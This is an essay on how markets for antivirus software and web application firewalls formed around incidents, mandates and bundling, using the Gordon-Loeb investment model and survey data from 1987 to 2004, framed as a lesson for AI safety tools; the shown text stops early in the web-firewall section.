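# How markets for antivirus, web application firewalls and cloud security formed around major incidents, and what that suggests for AI safety tools

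## What it means for a security market to form, and why firms buy protection late

Computer security products are programs and services that people and organizations buy to keep attackers out of their computers, or to limit the damage once an attacker is in. Antivirus software finds and removes malicious programs on a computer. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) software scans the systems a company rents from a cloud provider for unsafe settings, such as a storage folder open to the whole internet. The newest product categories concern artificial intelligence (AI). AI security products protect an organization that uses AI, for example by filtering a model's inputs and outputs. AI assurance gives outsiders evidence that an AI system is safe or well run, such as an audit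 or a certificate.

People who sell and study security products often say that customers buy them only after a disaster or when a rule forces them to. If that is right, AI safety tools will find few customers until something goes badly wrong or a legislature acts. Antivirus software, web application firewalls and cloud security posture management have existed long enough for us to test the claim. We first need to define what it means for a market to form, because the phrase covers several events that can happen years apart.

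### Four dates

The first sale is the date a vendor first offered the product for money. It shows that someone could build the product and expected it to sell, but it isn't evidence of demand, because a category can have vendors for years with hardly any buyers.

A landmark incident is a security failure or scare that became widely known outside the security trade, such as one a chief executive would have read about in a newspaper. The date of the landmark incident is the easiest to misuse in hindsight. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that around the turn of the century a new worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) took down large parts of the internet every few months. With incidents that frequent, any rise in sales comes shortly after one of them, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the incident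 caused the rise.

The date of the first binding requirement is when a law or contract first required some organizations to use the control. Guidance and voluntary standards do not count. Even this date only roughly marks when firms start buying, since they may buy in anticipation of a rule or ignore it until somebody enforces it.

The last date is when most potential buyers are using the product. It is the hardest to establish because it depends on who counts as a potential buyer, and sales figures are a poor guide to use. Bundling, which means including a protection in an operating system, cloud service or larger product instead of selling it separately, can put a product on nearly every machine while separate sales shrink. Firms also sometimes pay for a licence and never switch the product on. Car seat belts had the same gap between having protection and using it. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues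 (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, note that it took one set of laws to make manufacturers fit belts and another to make people buckle them.

None of the four dates shows whether the product works. Healey helped run the response at an investment bank in January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm struck and the bank cut itself off from the internet for a week. The bank had a strong security team and a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses, but by Healey's account neither helped against Slammer or its predecessors, all of which exploited flaws in Microsoft's software. This is one practitioner's recollection of one bank, but the bank was a well-equipped buyer and the losses ran to millions of dollars.

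### Public and private mandates

A public mandate is a law or government regulation that requires firms to use a security control. A private mandate is a similar requirement set by a contract, for example with a card network, an insurer or a large customer. A firm that breaks a public mandate faces government enforcement, and can escape the rule only by leaving the regulated activity or the country. Breaking a private mandate exposes the firm to higher fees, a rejected insurance claim or the loss of a customer. The firm can in principle take its business elsewhere, but that is not very practical for a shop whose customers nearly all pay by card.

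Rules also differ in how directly they apply to a product. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, requires listed companies to keep sound internal controls over financial reporting. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) argued that the act had given firms a strong incentive to do more about security because they keep their accounts on computers. He conceded that nobody had directly tested its effect on security spending.

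Either sort of mandate changes how a security purchase competes for money inside a firm. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues write that companies often class investments as generating revenue, saving costs or meeting an obligation. Revenue projects have the advantage because investors reward growth. Security is normally classed as a cost saving, but what it saves is losses that never happen, which nobody can observe. A mandate makes the same product an obligation. Its benefit is then avoiding a penalty, which a manager can estimate far more easily than the losses from a breach that did not occur.

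A firm may then make a compliance purchase, buying a product mainly to satisfy a rule, whether or not it uses the product well. Such a purchase can do harm. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues show that if a firm already divides a fixed security budget in the best way, a rule that shifts money towards particular controls lowers the firm's security.

### Costs that fall on other people

A firm buys protection late if it delays even though the product would have prevented more harm than it cost, counting harm to everyone. One reason firms delay is external cost, meaning harm that a failure causes to people outside the organization that could have prevented it.

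Antivirus software is the standard example. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* reports the economist Hal Varian's point that a user might happily spend $100 to protect a computer against attack but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* summarizes work by Camp and Wolfram, who compared an insecure computer on the internet to a coal fire whose owner does not pay for the smoke, and proposed credits that firms could trade like carbon credits.

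Anderson's best evidence that it matters who bears the losses comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries surely differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that high spending doesn't necessarily mean good protection.

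Firms do not seem to correct for external costs out of concern for the public. The executives whom Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed gave these costs little or no weight when deciding what to spend.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

A firm that wants protection may still hesitate because it cannot tell a good product from a bad one. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this problem can stop trade. Suppose that cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, that each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car should then be sold. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars have the same price, p. Only owners of cars worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value the average car at three quarters of p, which is less than they would have to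 pay. This is true at any price, so no cars are sold.

Anderson argues that security products suffer from a milder form of this problem, in which bad products drive out good ones. A used-car buyer finds out within months whether the car runs, but a company that suffers no breach after installing a filter cannot easily tell whether the filter stopped attacks or there were none.

Akerlof lists institutions that make up for missing information, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Anderson is sceptical about how well two such remedies, brand names and independent evaluation, work in security. Managers buy products they know to be mediocre from big suppliers because they won't be fired for it. The rigour of an independent evaluation depends on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an early American standard for secure computers, the government evaluated products that it intended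 to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product, and so has a motive to look for the most lenient one.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects to the whole analogy. It disputes that sellers know any better than buyers whether their products work, and proposes the name "Market for Silver Bullets". The post cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The result shows that buyers are ignorant, which both accounts predict, but it doesn't show what sellers know. A guarantee can reveal a product's quality if the seller knows it, but otherwise somebody has to run tests.

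### Waiting for better information

A firm may also benefit from waiting when it is unsure how likely a loss is. Gordon testified that this "wait-and-see" approach is consistent with real options theory, which puts a value on being able to postpone a decision.

Waiting to buy protection can be the better choice even when buying immediately would be profitable. In a hypothetical example, a security system costs $400,000 once and lasts four years. The firm thinks the system is equally likely to save $300,000 a year or nothing, and expects to learn which within a year. If it buys at once, its expected gain is half of $1.2 million minus the $400,000 price, or $200,000. If it waits a year, half the time it learns that the threat is real, pays $400,000 and saves $900,000 over the remaining three years, and half the time it pays nothing. Its expected gain is then $250,000, even though it may lose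 $300,000 while waiting. A breach at another company can provide the information for free.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, put the size of the purchase into a formula. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Let L be the potential loss, which Gordon and Loeb define as the money lost in a breach multiplied by the probability that an attack comes. Extra spending of z dollars lowers the breach probability from v to S(z,v), with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. The firm picks z to minimise the sum of its remaining expected loss and its spending:

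S(z,v)L + z

One simple form for S is v/(az+1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. The sum is smallest where one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, that is, where avL/(az+1)² = 1. Solving for z gives

z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a

When avL is below 1 the formula gives a negative number, and the best the firm can do is spend nothing.

This example assumes a potential loss L of $5 million and a = 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 of spending halves the breach probability. At v = 0.1, avL is 5, its square root is about 2.24, and the firm spends about $124,000. The table varies one assumption at a time.

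| Case | avL | Best spending | Breach probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: v = 0.1, L = $5 million | 5 | $124,000 | 4.5% |
| An incident raises the firm's estimate to v = 0.4 | 20 | $347,000 | 8.9% |
| Half of the loss falls on others, so the firm counts L = $2.5 million | 2.5 | $58,000 | 6.3% |
| Each dollar buys twice the protection: a = 0.00002 | 10 | $108,000 | 3.2% |
| The firm thinks a breach unlikely: v = 0.015 | 0.75 | $0 | 1.5% |

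In this example, an incident that raises the firm's estimate of the danger nearly triples its spending, even if the danger itself has not changed. The firm still spends too little when part of the loss falls on others. If others bear half of the loss and the estimate rises to 0.4, the firm spends about $216,000, while $347,000 would be best for everyone. That shortfall is twice as large in dollars as it was before the incident.

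In the row with cheaper protection, the firm ends up safer and pays less, so a product can spread while its vendors' revenue per customer falls.

Gordon and Loeb also prove that, for the two families of S they examine, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. For the form in the table, the ceiling is 25%. But Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a function that meets all of the original conditions and calls for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. It also shows that relaxing one technical condition on smoothness brings the figure close to 100%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, reports that mathematicians have since proved the 37% rule for a large group of functions, and notes that the rule can fail outside that group.

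Under the other family of functions in the 2002 paper, a firm spends nothing on a very exposed system because protecting it costs too much. With a = 0.00001 and a potential loss of $400,000, the firm spends nothing when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. In this model, an incident that persuades managers that their defences are hopeless could reduce spending.

Some of the model's limits matter for the history of security products. It assumes no fixed costs, whereas a firm often has to buy a whole product and hire someone to run it. Gordon and Loeb accept that a large enough fixed cost would stop the purchase. The model covers a single period, so it gives how much to spend but not when. It excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, and there is no simple way to find v or L in practice. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in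 the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, object that the model and its extensions rely mostly on restrictive assumptions. The dollar figures in the table are best read as showing the direction of effects, not their size.

### Three rival claims

The first claim is that incidents create security markets. In the model's terms, they raise v, or the perceived chance of an attack. Healey, drawing on Jon Lindsay, credits widespread Chinese hacking with spurring much of modern network defence. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues found in four case studies that firms raised security spending immediately after they suffered a major breach. If the claim holds for whole markets, use of security products should rise soon after a landmark incident, including among firms that were not victims and that no rule covers.

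A competing explanation is that firms buy protection because mandates require it. Without a mandate, the firm in the last row of the table spends nothing and carries an expected loss of $75,000. A $50,000 control would cut that loss to $50,000, for a total cost of $100,000, so the firm will refuse it unless the expected penalty for refusing is above $25,000. If this explanation is right, buying should cluster among the firms that a rule covers, near the date it takes effect, while equally exposed firms outside the rule hold back.

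The remaining claim is that products spread when they become cheap or come built in. If so, use would pass 50% after a fall in price or a decision by a platform's owner, perhaps with no incident or rule around that time. Healey's account of the worms offers some support. One reason he gives for their decline is that Microsoft, under pressure from companies and policymakers, stopped 8,500 employees from working on new Windows features for two months and retrained its staff to write safer software.

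That pressure, however, came after years of worms. Incidents can lead to rules and can push vendors to bundle products, so the same sequence of dates may fit all three claims. Telling them apart requires cases where one cause was present without the others, such as a notorious breach that didn't lead to a new rule, or two similar groups of firms where a rule covered only one.

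## Antivirus software, 1987 to 2004

### The first viruses and the first scanners

A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs or onto other disks, and runs when somebody uses them. Alan Solomon, in *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, dates the first one for IBM-compatible PCs to 1986. Two programmers, Basit and Amjad, realised that a PC started with a floppy disk in its drive runs the code in the disk's first sector, the boot sector. They replaced that code with a program that stayed in memory and copied itself onto other floppies. In 1987 the University of Delaware began finding disks labelled "(c) Brain". By Solomon's account, the Brain virus did nothing except copy itself and write the label. Solomon wrote and sold one of the early British antivirus products, so he writes as an insider and sometimes as a competitor.

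The first scanners detected viruses by their signatures. A signature, or search string, was a sequence of bytes, perhaps two dozen long, that appeared in the virus but was unlikely to appear in ordinary programs. A researcher chose it after taking apart a copy of the virus. The scanner read through the files and boot sectors on a disk and reported any match with its list of signatures.

A signature scanner finds only viruses that somebody has already analysed, so it becomes less useful with each new virus. Solomon counted 200 to 300 viruses in December 1990 and 1,000 a year later. Some of the new ones were polymorphic, meaning that each copy encrypted itself differently and left almost no constant bytes to search for. Vendors had to write a separate set of logical tests for each polymorphic virus, and some could not. The polymorphic virus Tequila spread widely from April 1991, but Solomon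 writes that not all the major scanners could detect it reliably until September. Reliable detection mattered because a scanner that missed one infected file in a hundred left enough behind to restart the outbreak.

Buyers could not easily see such differences, the problem Akerlof described for used cars. An attempt at independent testing went badly. *Software Hard Sell* (Quittner, 1992), a New York Newsday article, describes how the National Computer Security Association (NCSA), a for-profit trade body, offered to certify antivirus products for $500 each. No vendor came forward until John McAfee, the best-known American seller, paid to have his own product and a selection of rivals tested. In February 1992 his scored 100 percent and the other five scored between 44 and 88 percent. The comparison left out two of his strongest competitors, including Solomon's. The association's founder, David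 Stang, told Quittner that McAfee had complained about an earlier test, and that he ran this second one with viruses McAfee supplied. McAfee defended the test and said nobody could have manipulated the scores.

### Free copies and paid licences

McAfee was an engineer at Lockheed who ran a bulletin board, a computer that people could dial into by modem to exchange messages and files. Jacobson reports in *Network Associates, Inc*, a company history, that McAfee began distributing his first scanner there in 1987 as shareware, which users could copy freely and were supposed to pay for if they found it useful. An editor at Shareware Magazine told Quittner that only about 10 percent of shareware users paid.

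McAfee's income came from companies. Individuals tried the scanner at home and took it to work, and their employers then bought a licence for the whole site. His sales agent for the Mid-Atlantic states quoted prices of $3,250 to $20,000, depending on the number of PCs. Because customers downloaded the program, McAfee needed no factory, boxes or warehouse, and could issue a new version almost every month, while most software companies did so about every 18 months. In 1993 the company had only 36 employees, and its after-tax profit was about 45 percent of revenue.

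This was a cheap way to deliver a product that needed constant updating, but it took some years to earn much. Solomon recalls that in 1988 small vendors charged £5 or $10 and sold very little, because "no-one was paying serious cash to solve a potential problem". Peter Norton, whose name later appeared on one of the best-selling antivirus products, told an interviewer that year that viruses were an urban legend, like crocodiles in the New York sewers. McAfee set up a company in 1989 and lost $95,000 on revenue of $48,000. Revenue rose to $1.6 million in 1990 and $6.9 million in 1991.

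### What the Morris worm started

The first landmark incident in computer security began on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), it hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then connected within 24 hours.

Antivirus software was available before the Morris worm, although Bitdefender, an antivirus company, presents the first product, which it names as Dr. Solomon's Anti-Virus Toolkit, as the industry's response to the worm. McAfee was distributing a scanner in 1987, and other vendors were selling theirs during 1988. Solomon says he wrote the Toolkit because of a virus called Jerusalem, which had infected a large financial institution and tied up dozens of people for several days. He concluded that the staff could have handled the outbreak themselves with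 a decent detector. His history does not mention the Morris worm. The worm also attacked Unix machines on a network, while the scanners of the time checked the disks of PCs, so buying one would not have protected against a second worm.

The worm did prompt the government to organize. The National Computer Security Center's *8 November Post Mortem Meeting on the Virus Propagation* (1988) records that military, civilian agency and university researchers met within six days to compare what they had seen. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) followed a second meeting on 14 November. The Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which still issues warnings about security flaws, was set up within weeks of the worm.

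A much less serious scare brought IBM into the market. In March 1989 a Dutch caller told a British researcher about a virus called Datacrime, which would wipe part of the hard disk on any day after 12 October. Solomon writes that it was very unlikely to spread, but magazines embellished the story. The Dutch police commissioned a detector and sold it at police stations for $1, but had to replace it because it raised false alarms. Large Dutch companies asked IBM whether viruses were a serious threat. IBM already had a scanner for its own use, because an outbreak at one of its sites in 1988 had forced it to warn customers that they might have been infected. The company feared it would look negligent if it kept the scanner to itself and customers lost data. It sent the program to customers in September 1989, and Kaspersky's *Year 1989* records that it went on sale in October for $35. Many large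 companies then scanned their computers for the first time. Hardly any found Datacrime, though some found more common viruses.

### Why most large organizations had not bought by 1991

Larger software companies followed IBM. Symantec launched Norton AntiVirus in December 1990 and Central Point Software launched a rival in April 1991, before any virus had caused a publicly known disaster. They still had few customers. In October 1991, the market research firm Dataquest interviewed 600 business and government organizations that had more than 300 PCs. According to the San Jose Mercury News' *Survey Deflates Computer-Virus Dangers* (1991), about 63 percent had found a virus that year, but only 15 percent had installed antivirus software. The article doesn't make clear whether the 15 percent refers to all the organizations or only to those that had found a virus.

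Judging by Dataquest's figures, waiting to buy antivirus software may have been reasonable for a manager who looked only at repair bills. Nine percent of the organizations had suffered what Dataquest called a disaster, meaning an incident that affected at least 25 PCs or diskettes, and the average repair cost was $6,200. The expected cost of a disaster was therefore about $560 per organization over those ten months, while McAfee's cheapest corporate licence cost $3,250. This comparison leaves out smaller incidents and lost working time. Of the affected organizations, 62 percent reported lost working time, but Dataquest did not add it up.

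In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, IBM researchers Kephart and White point out that when Dataquest found that 63 percent of organizations had encountered a virus, the New York Times reported it as 63 percent of PC users. An organization with 10,000 PCs is almost certain to find a virus on one of them, so the error made the problem look about a thousand times worse than it was. Kephart and White converted Dataquest's results into 0.82 incidents per 1,000 PCs in the third quarter of 1991. The rate in IBM's own records was 0.90.

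### The Michelangelo scare of March 1992

Researchers discovered the Michelangelo virus in early 1991. Like Brain, it spread in the boot sectors of floppy disks, but it could also infect hard disks. If anyone started an infected PC on 6 March of any year, the virus overwrote the hard disk with random data. Cluley (2012), who worked for Solomon at the time, writes in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* that the Australian researcher Roger Riordan chose the name after a friend mentioned sharing a 6 March birthday with the artist. Nobody knows whether the virus's author had the artist in mind.

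The story reached the press in January 1992, when the PC maker Leading Edge admitted that it had shipped up to 500 infected computers. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a day-by-day record of the coverage, shows how estimates of the number of infections grew. On 29 January the UPI news agency reported McAfee's count of about 6,000 infection reports during 1991 and predicted that the virus could erase data on hundreds of thousands of computers. On 11 February Reuters reported, citing McAfee, that five million PCs were infected worldwide. Ten days later a product manager at Central Point, one of McAfee's competitors, also said as many as five million, including 500,000 in the United States. By 2 March the Associated Press was reporting five million as an accepted estimate, and ABC had devoted an episode of "Nightline" to the virus. The next day Reuters reported that McAfee was receiving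 about 120 reports of Michelangelo a day, which some experts found hard to reconcile with millions of infections.

People hurried to buy antivirus software. Egghead Software, the largest discount software retailer in the United States, told Quittner that its antivirus sales were up 3,000 percent. A Norton executive said that the company's antivirus sales had increased fivefold and that it had made no extra stock in advance. Users of the online service CompuServe downloaded antivirus programs 49,000 times in one week. McAfee would not disclose his sales, but said the scare had cost his company money because his staff were busy giving free advice.

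The widely remembered Egghead figure is a spokesman's remark about one retailer during a panic, with no starting level or time period. If Egghead normally sold very little antivirus software, a modest number of sales would produce a huge percentage increase. Much of the demand was also met by free or inexpensive software. Magid (1992), in *Michelangelo Virus Is Alive and Virulent, Waiting for March 6*, listed the leading products at $99 to $150 but noted that Symantec was giving away a version of Norton that removed only Michelangelo. Symantec said more than 250,000 people obtained it. The University of Hamburg received 28 mailbags of requests for its own free tool after German television mentioned it.

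Michelangelo did very little damage on 6 March. AT&T, which operated about 250,000 PCs, reported that the virus had erased data on two of them. Solomon estimates that between 5,000 and 10,000 machines went down worldwide, and McAfee estimated that day that at least 10,000 had. Cluley's company received a few dozen reports, but he doubts that the virus caused all of them, since anyone whose computer failed that day would have blamed it.

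McAfee and others replied that the damage was small because the warnings had worked. Some people certainly did remove the virus in time, but that does not make the forecast plausible. Rosenberger's figures imply that the United States had about 60 million PCs, so 500,000 infections would be roughly one PC in 120. At that rate AT&T would have had about 2,000 infected machines and would have had to clean all but two of them in time.

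The best evidence on how common the Michelangelo virus was comes from IBM. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, used records of every virus incident among several hundred thousand PCs. They believed these PCs were typical of Fortune 500 companies, except that a central team tracked and dealt with each incident. In the two weeks before 6 March 1992, reports rose to the highest level IBM had recorded. This was because people were searching their disks and finding infections that had been there for days or weeks, not because viruses were suddenly spreading faster. They found Stoned, then the most common virus in the world, about three times as often as Michelangelo. White and colleagues estimated that random hardware failures would destroy about as many hard disks on 6 March as Michelangelo would.

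Reports then fell below their earlier level for some months, partly because people had found infections in early March that they would otherwise have found in April, and partly because so many people had checked their machines at once that fewer infected disks were left in circulation. The PCs in IBM's sample already had antivirus software, so the rise in reports there came from people using what they had.

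### Whether the demand lasted

McAfee's accounts provide a rough test of whether the scare created lasting customers. The company went public in October 1992. Its figures for early 1992 can be calculated from growth rates in McAfee Associates (1993), a press release on its second-quarter results, and the 1991 figure comes from Jacobson.

| Period | McAfee's revenue |
|---|---|
| Average quarter of 1991 | $1.7 million |
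| January to March 1992 | about $2.9 million |
| April to June 1992 | about $3.4 million |
| January to March 1993 | $4.1 million |
| April to June 1993 | $4.3 million |

McAfee's revenue was higher in the quarter after the Michelangelo scare than in the quarter of the scare, and higher again a year later. But it had already been growing fast. If it had kept rising by the same dollar amount each quarter as it did between 1990 and 1991, it would have reached about $2.6 million in the first quarter of 1992 and $2.9 million in the second. Actual revenue was about $0.4 million and $0.5 million higher. That gap is a crude estimate of how much revenue the scare added, based on one company and an assumption of linear growth.

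Licence bookings, the value of the contracts customers signed, also stayed at their post-scare level and grew slowly from there. They were nearly $5.2 million in the second quarter of 1993, almost 10 percent more than the roughly $4.7 million of a year earlier. By contrast, revenue had more than quadrupled between 1990 and 1991, when no virus was widely known to the public.

The scare probably helped McAfee most with investors. The company's share sale on 6 October 1992 raised $42 million, about six times the previous year's revenue, and Cluley thinks the publicity contributed. Quittner reported in early April, before the publicity had faded, that venture capitalists had recently put $10 million into the company and, according to McAfee, were waiting to sell stock to the public. In early 1993 the share price fell from the mid-20s to below ten dollars, amid stories that McAfee's virus-removal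 program was damaging computers.

The Michelangelo scare hurt the antivirus industry as a whole. An editorial in the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1992) accused vendors of feigning sympathy for users while profiting from every crisis. Bates (1993), in *Throwback Thursday*, reported that many companies had record sales before Michelangelo day and that the public had distrusted the industry's figures ever since. The software company XTree left the antivirus business in early 1993. The scare also did not persuade everyone to take precautions, as Ramsay (1992) told readers of Canada's Financial Post that October in *There are 400 viruses waiting to infect your machine*. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1994) reported a British survey in which over a third of respondents had suffered disruption from viruses, and concluded that many organizations had still done too little because they believed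 "It won't happen to me".

### How far antivirus had spread by 1998

Surveys trace the spread of antivirus software through large organizations, but they did not all measure the same thing.

| Survey | Who answered | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataquest, October 1991 | 600 organizations with more than 300 PCs | 15% | Organizations that had installed antivirus software |
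| NCSA, 1996 | 300 large sites | 60% | PCs with some form of protection |
| NCSA, 1997 | 300 sites with 500 or more PCs | 73% | PCs with some form of protection |
| ICSA (the NCSA's new name), 1998 | 300 sites with 581,458 PCs | 98% | PCs that reportedly had antivirus software |

The 1991 figure in the table counts organizations and the later ones count PCs, so they are not directly comparable. NCSA (1997) also found that virtually all of its 300 sites used antivirus software on at least some desktop PCs, which allows a closer comparison with 1991. On that measure, the share of large organizations with any antivirus software rose from roughly 15 percent to nearly 100 percent in under six years.

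The NCSA survey's headline figure of 73 percent was for "some form of protection," which included users checking their diskettes by hand, programs that scanned the hard disk when the PC started, and programs that ran continuously in the background. Based on the survey's PC counts, background scanning covered about 40 percent of machines.

The 98 percent figure comes from Route Fifty's *Survey* (1998), a news report that does not define what it means for a PC to have antivirus software. The figure rose 25 points in one year, after rising 13 the year before. Companies may have made a real effort to install the software, or the survey may have covered different sites or asked a looser question. Almost a third of the 1998 respondents worked at government sites.

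The surveys also probably overstated use. Most of the 1997 sponsors, including McAfee, Symantec, Trend Micro and Solomon's company, sold antivirus software. The NCSA acknowledged that sites using antivirus were probably more willing to take part, and that respondents might inflate the number of protected machines to look good to the interviewer. Its consistency checks suggested that some answers could be wrong by as much as half. The surveys left out homes and small firms. They do support the conclusion that most PCs in large North American organizations had some protection by early 1996. The share of these PCs with protection passed half sometime between late 1991 and early 1996, but that range is too wide to link the change to Michelangelo.

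### What the software did about viruses

Antivirus software worked well for organizations that used it properly. When the companies in IBM's sample were first introducing it, the average incident infected 3.4 PCs. By 1991 the average was 1.6, and 80 percent of incidents infected no more than one PC. The share of infected machines that came from incidents involving more than five PCs fell from 59 percent to 19 percent over the same period. Kephart and White credit the software together with user training and a central office to which employees reported infections. They had no comparison group that bought the software and did nothing else, so it is unclear what the software would have achieved alone.

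White and colleagues were surprised to find that antivirus software had little to do with the rise and fall of viruses worldwide. They used a model based on the study of disease. Each day, an infected PC has some chance of passing the virus on (the birth rate) and some chance of somebody finding and removing it (the death rate). If the birth rate is higher, the virus can spread slowly until it levels off. If the death rate is higher, the virus dies out. Antivirus software raises the death rate, so under this model enough of it should eliminate viruses everywhere.

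By 1995, viruses that infect program files had fallen from about half of all incidents to around a tenth, while those that infect boot sectors kept rising. Scanners had long been able to detect all the common viruses of both kinds, so if scanners had caused the decline, boot viruses should have declined too. White and colleagues traced the difference to Windows 3.0 and 3.1. Windows often would not start on a PC with a file virus in memory, so the owner had to remove the virus, even without knowing it was there. Boot viruses usually caused no such trouble and went unnoticed. Other viruses also declined because PCs changed. Brain declined when PCs began to start from hard disks, and Stoned when 3.5-inch drives replaced the 5.25-inch drives it depended on.

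IBM sold antivirus software, so its researchers were arguing against their employer's commercial interest, which makes the finding more credible. However, they inferred world trends from how often viruses entered one set of well-run companies, which works only if those companies' exposure to the outside world stayed constant.

Users of antivirus software therefore mostly protected themselves. Removing an infection also slightly reduced the risk to others, but too few PCs outside these companies had the software for the effect to be noticeable. The NCSA nevertheless claimed in 1997 that if just 30 percent of the world's PCs ran current, full-time protection, "herd immunity" would nearly eliminate viruses. Its own survey casts some doubt on this. About 40 percent of the PCs at its sites had full-time scanning, yet reported infections rose from about 14 per 1,000 PCs in February 1996 to 34 a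 year later. However, those sites exchanged disks and documents with less protected PCs elsewhere, and better detection may itself have increased reports.

### Concept, Melissa and ILOVEYOU

A new sort of virus accounted for most of that rise. Concept, first distributed in July 1995, was a macro virus, carried in the small programs, or macros, that a Microsoft Word document can contain. People who would never have e-mailed a program sent each other documents every day. By early 1997 Concept had infected 49 percent of the NCSA's sites, and the NCSA thought it had spread faster than any earlier virus. "We thought it was leveling off," Peter Tippett of the NCSA said in *Costly Computer Gremlins Sneak Back*, a Christian Science Monitor report on the 1996 survey.

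Protection rose from 60 to 73 percent of PCs while Concept was spreading. Concept had no set date for doing damage, and most users did not notice it. If it increased antivirus sales, it did so through a steady flow of infections that kept support staff busy. The NCSA found a hint of this when it compared each site's protection with the time since its last disaster, meaning an outbreak of at least 25 infections. Sites with more protected machines tended to have had a disaster slightly more recently. The NCSA thought it more likely that outbreaks led sites to install antivirus software than that the software failed to prevent outbreaks. The correlations were tiny, none stronger than 0.15, so they are at best consistent with the claim that firms buy antivirus software after their own outbreaks.

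Melissa and ILOVEYOU came later and were far better known. Melissa, a Word macro virus that appeared on 26 March 1999, e-mailed infected documents to the first 50 entries in a victim's address book, many of which were whole distribution lists. *Special case* (1999), an excerpt from that year's ICSA survey, reports 3,650 infected PCs at 20 organizations, or about 76 of every 1,000 PCs there. The survey found no significant difference between Melissa and other outbreaks in server downtime, recovery time or cost, although with only 20 cases it could have missed a moderate difference. ILOVEYOU spread around the world in May 2000 as an e-mail attachment disguised as a love letter.

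By then large organizations already reported antivirus software on nearly all their PCs, so neither outbreak can explain why they first bought it. Each could still have led households and small firms to buy it. For existing customers, the outbreaks showed that monthly updates were too slow. A scanner could not recognise Melissa until its vendor had analysed the virus and the customer had installed the new signature, and Melissa could spread through a company in a working day. White and colleagues had warned in 1995 that the internet would force vendors to respond to new viruses faster than people could by hand.

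### Written requirements and built-in scanners

Large organizations adopted antivirus software without a general mandate. *Computer Viruses and Related Threats* (Wack and Carnahan, 1989), a management guide written for the US standards agency, did not require anyone to buy a scanner. A requirement covering many private firms came in December 2004, when the card industry's security standard told merchants to use antivirus software and keep it up to date. Individual agencies, customers or card companies may have required it earlier, so the date of the first binding requirement is uncertain. But large organizations had reported almost universal use six years before the card standard, and nothing in the NCSA's account of its surveys suggests that they were responding to a rule.

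PC makers began bundling antivirus software during the Michelangelo scare. Osicom announced on 28 January 1992 that it would include the software with every computer. Leading Edge did the same three weeks later, after one of its own shipments was infected. Both companies were protecting their reputations as suppliers, as IBM had been in 1989. In March 1993, Microsoft included an antivirus scanner in MS-DOS 6, the operating system on most PCs.

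The paid market survived Microsoft's scanner. McAfee's revenue grew to $90 million in 1995 and $181 million in 1996. By then only about 60 percent of it came from antivirus programs, but that was still around $109 million, nearly sixteen times the company's entire revenue in 1991. This is partly because a scanner on the operating system's installation disks could recognise only the viruses its makers knew about at the time, while companies were paying McAfee for a supply of new signatures, support and a licence covering all their machines.

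The paid market then narrowed to a few suppliers. *The Story of McAfee* (Sheridan, 2020) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who recalls that most customers used either Symantec or McAfee in 2002. By 2010, free self-updating products such as Avast and AVG were popular with consumers, and from 2012 Microsoft included a self-updating scanner in Windows 8. McAfee's revenue was just over $2 billion in 2009 and about $2 billion in 2020. Some of that stagnation came from its years under the chipmaker Intel, which bought it in 2010 and, according to the same analyst, let its products fall behind. Companies meanwhile moved to newer tools that monitor how programs behave, and insurers later began to require these tools.

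## Web application firewalls, 1998 to 2025

### What a web application firewall inspects

A network firewall allows or blocks traffic mainly based on its source, its destination and the service it uses. This gives a website little protection. An online shop, for example, has to accept requests from anybody, so its network firewall passes them to the web server without examining what visitors have typed.

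SQL injection is the best-known attack that gets in this way. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A shop might ask visitors for their e-mail address, then tell its database to find every order with that address. An attacker instead types a quotation mark followed by "or 1=1". The quotation mark ends the address, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, every order matches, and the shop displays all of its customers' records. A network firewall cannot distinguish the attacker's request from an ordinary customer's. The hacker magazine Phrack published an early description of the technique in December 1998.

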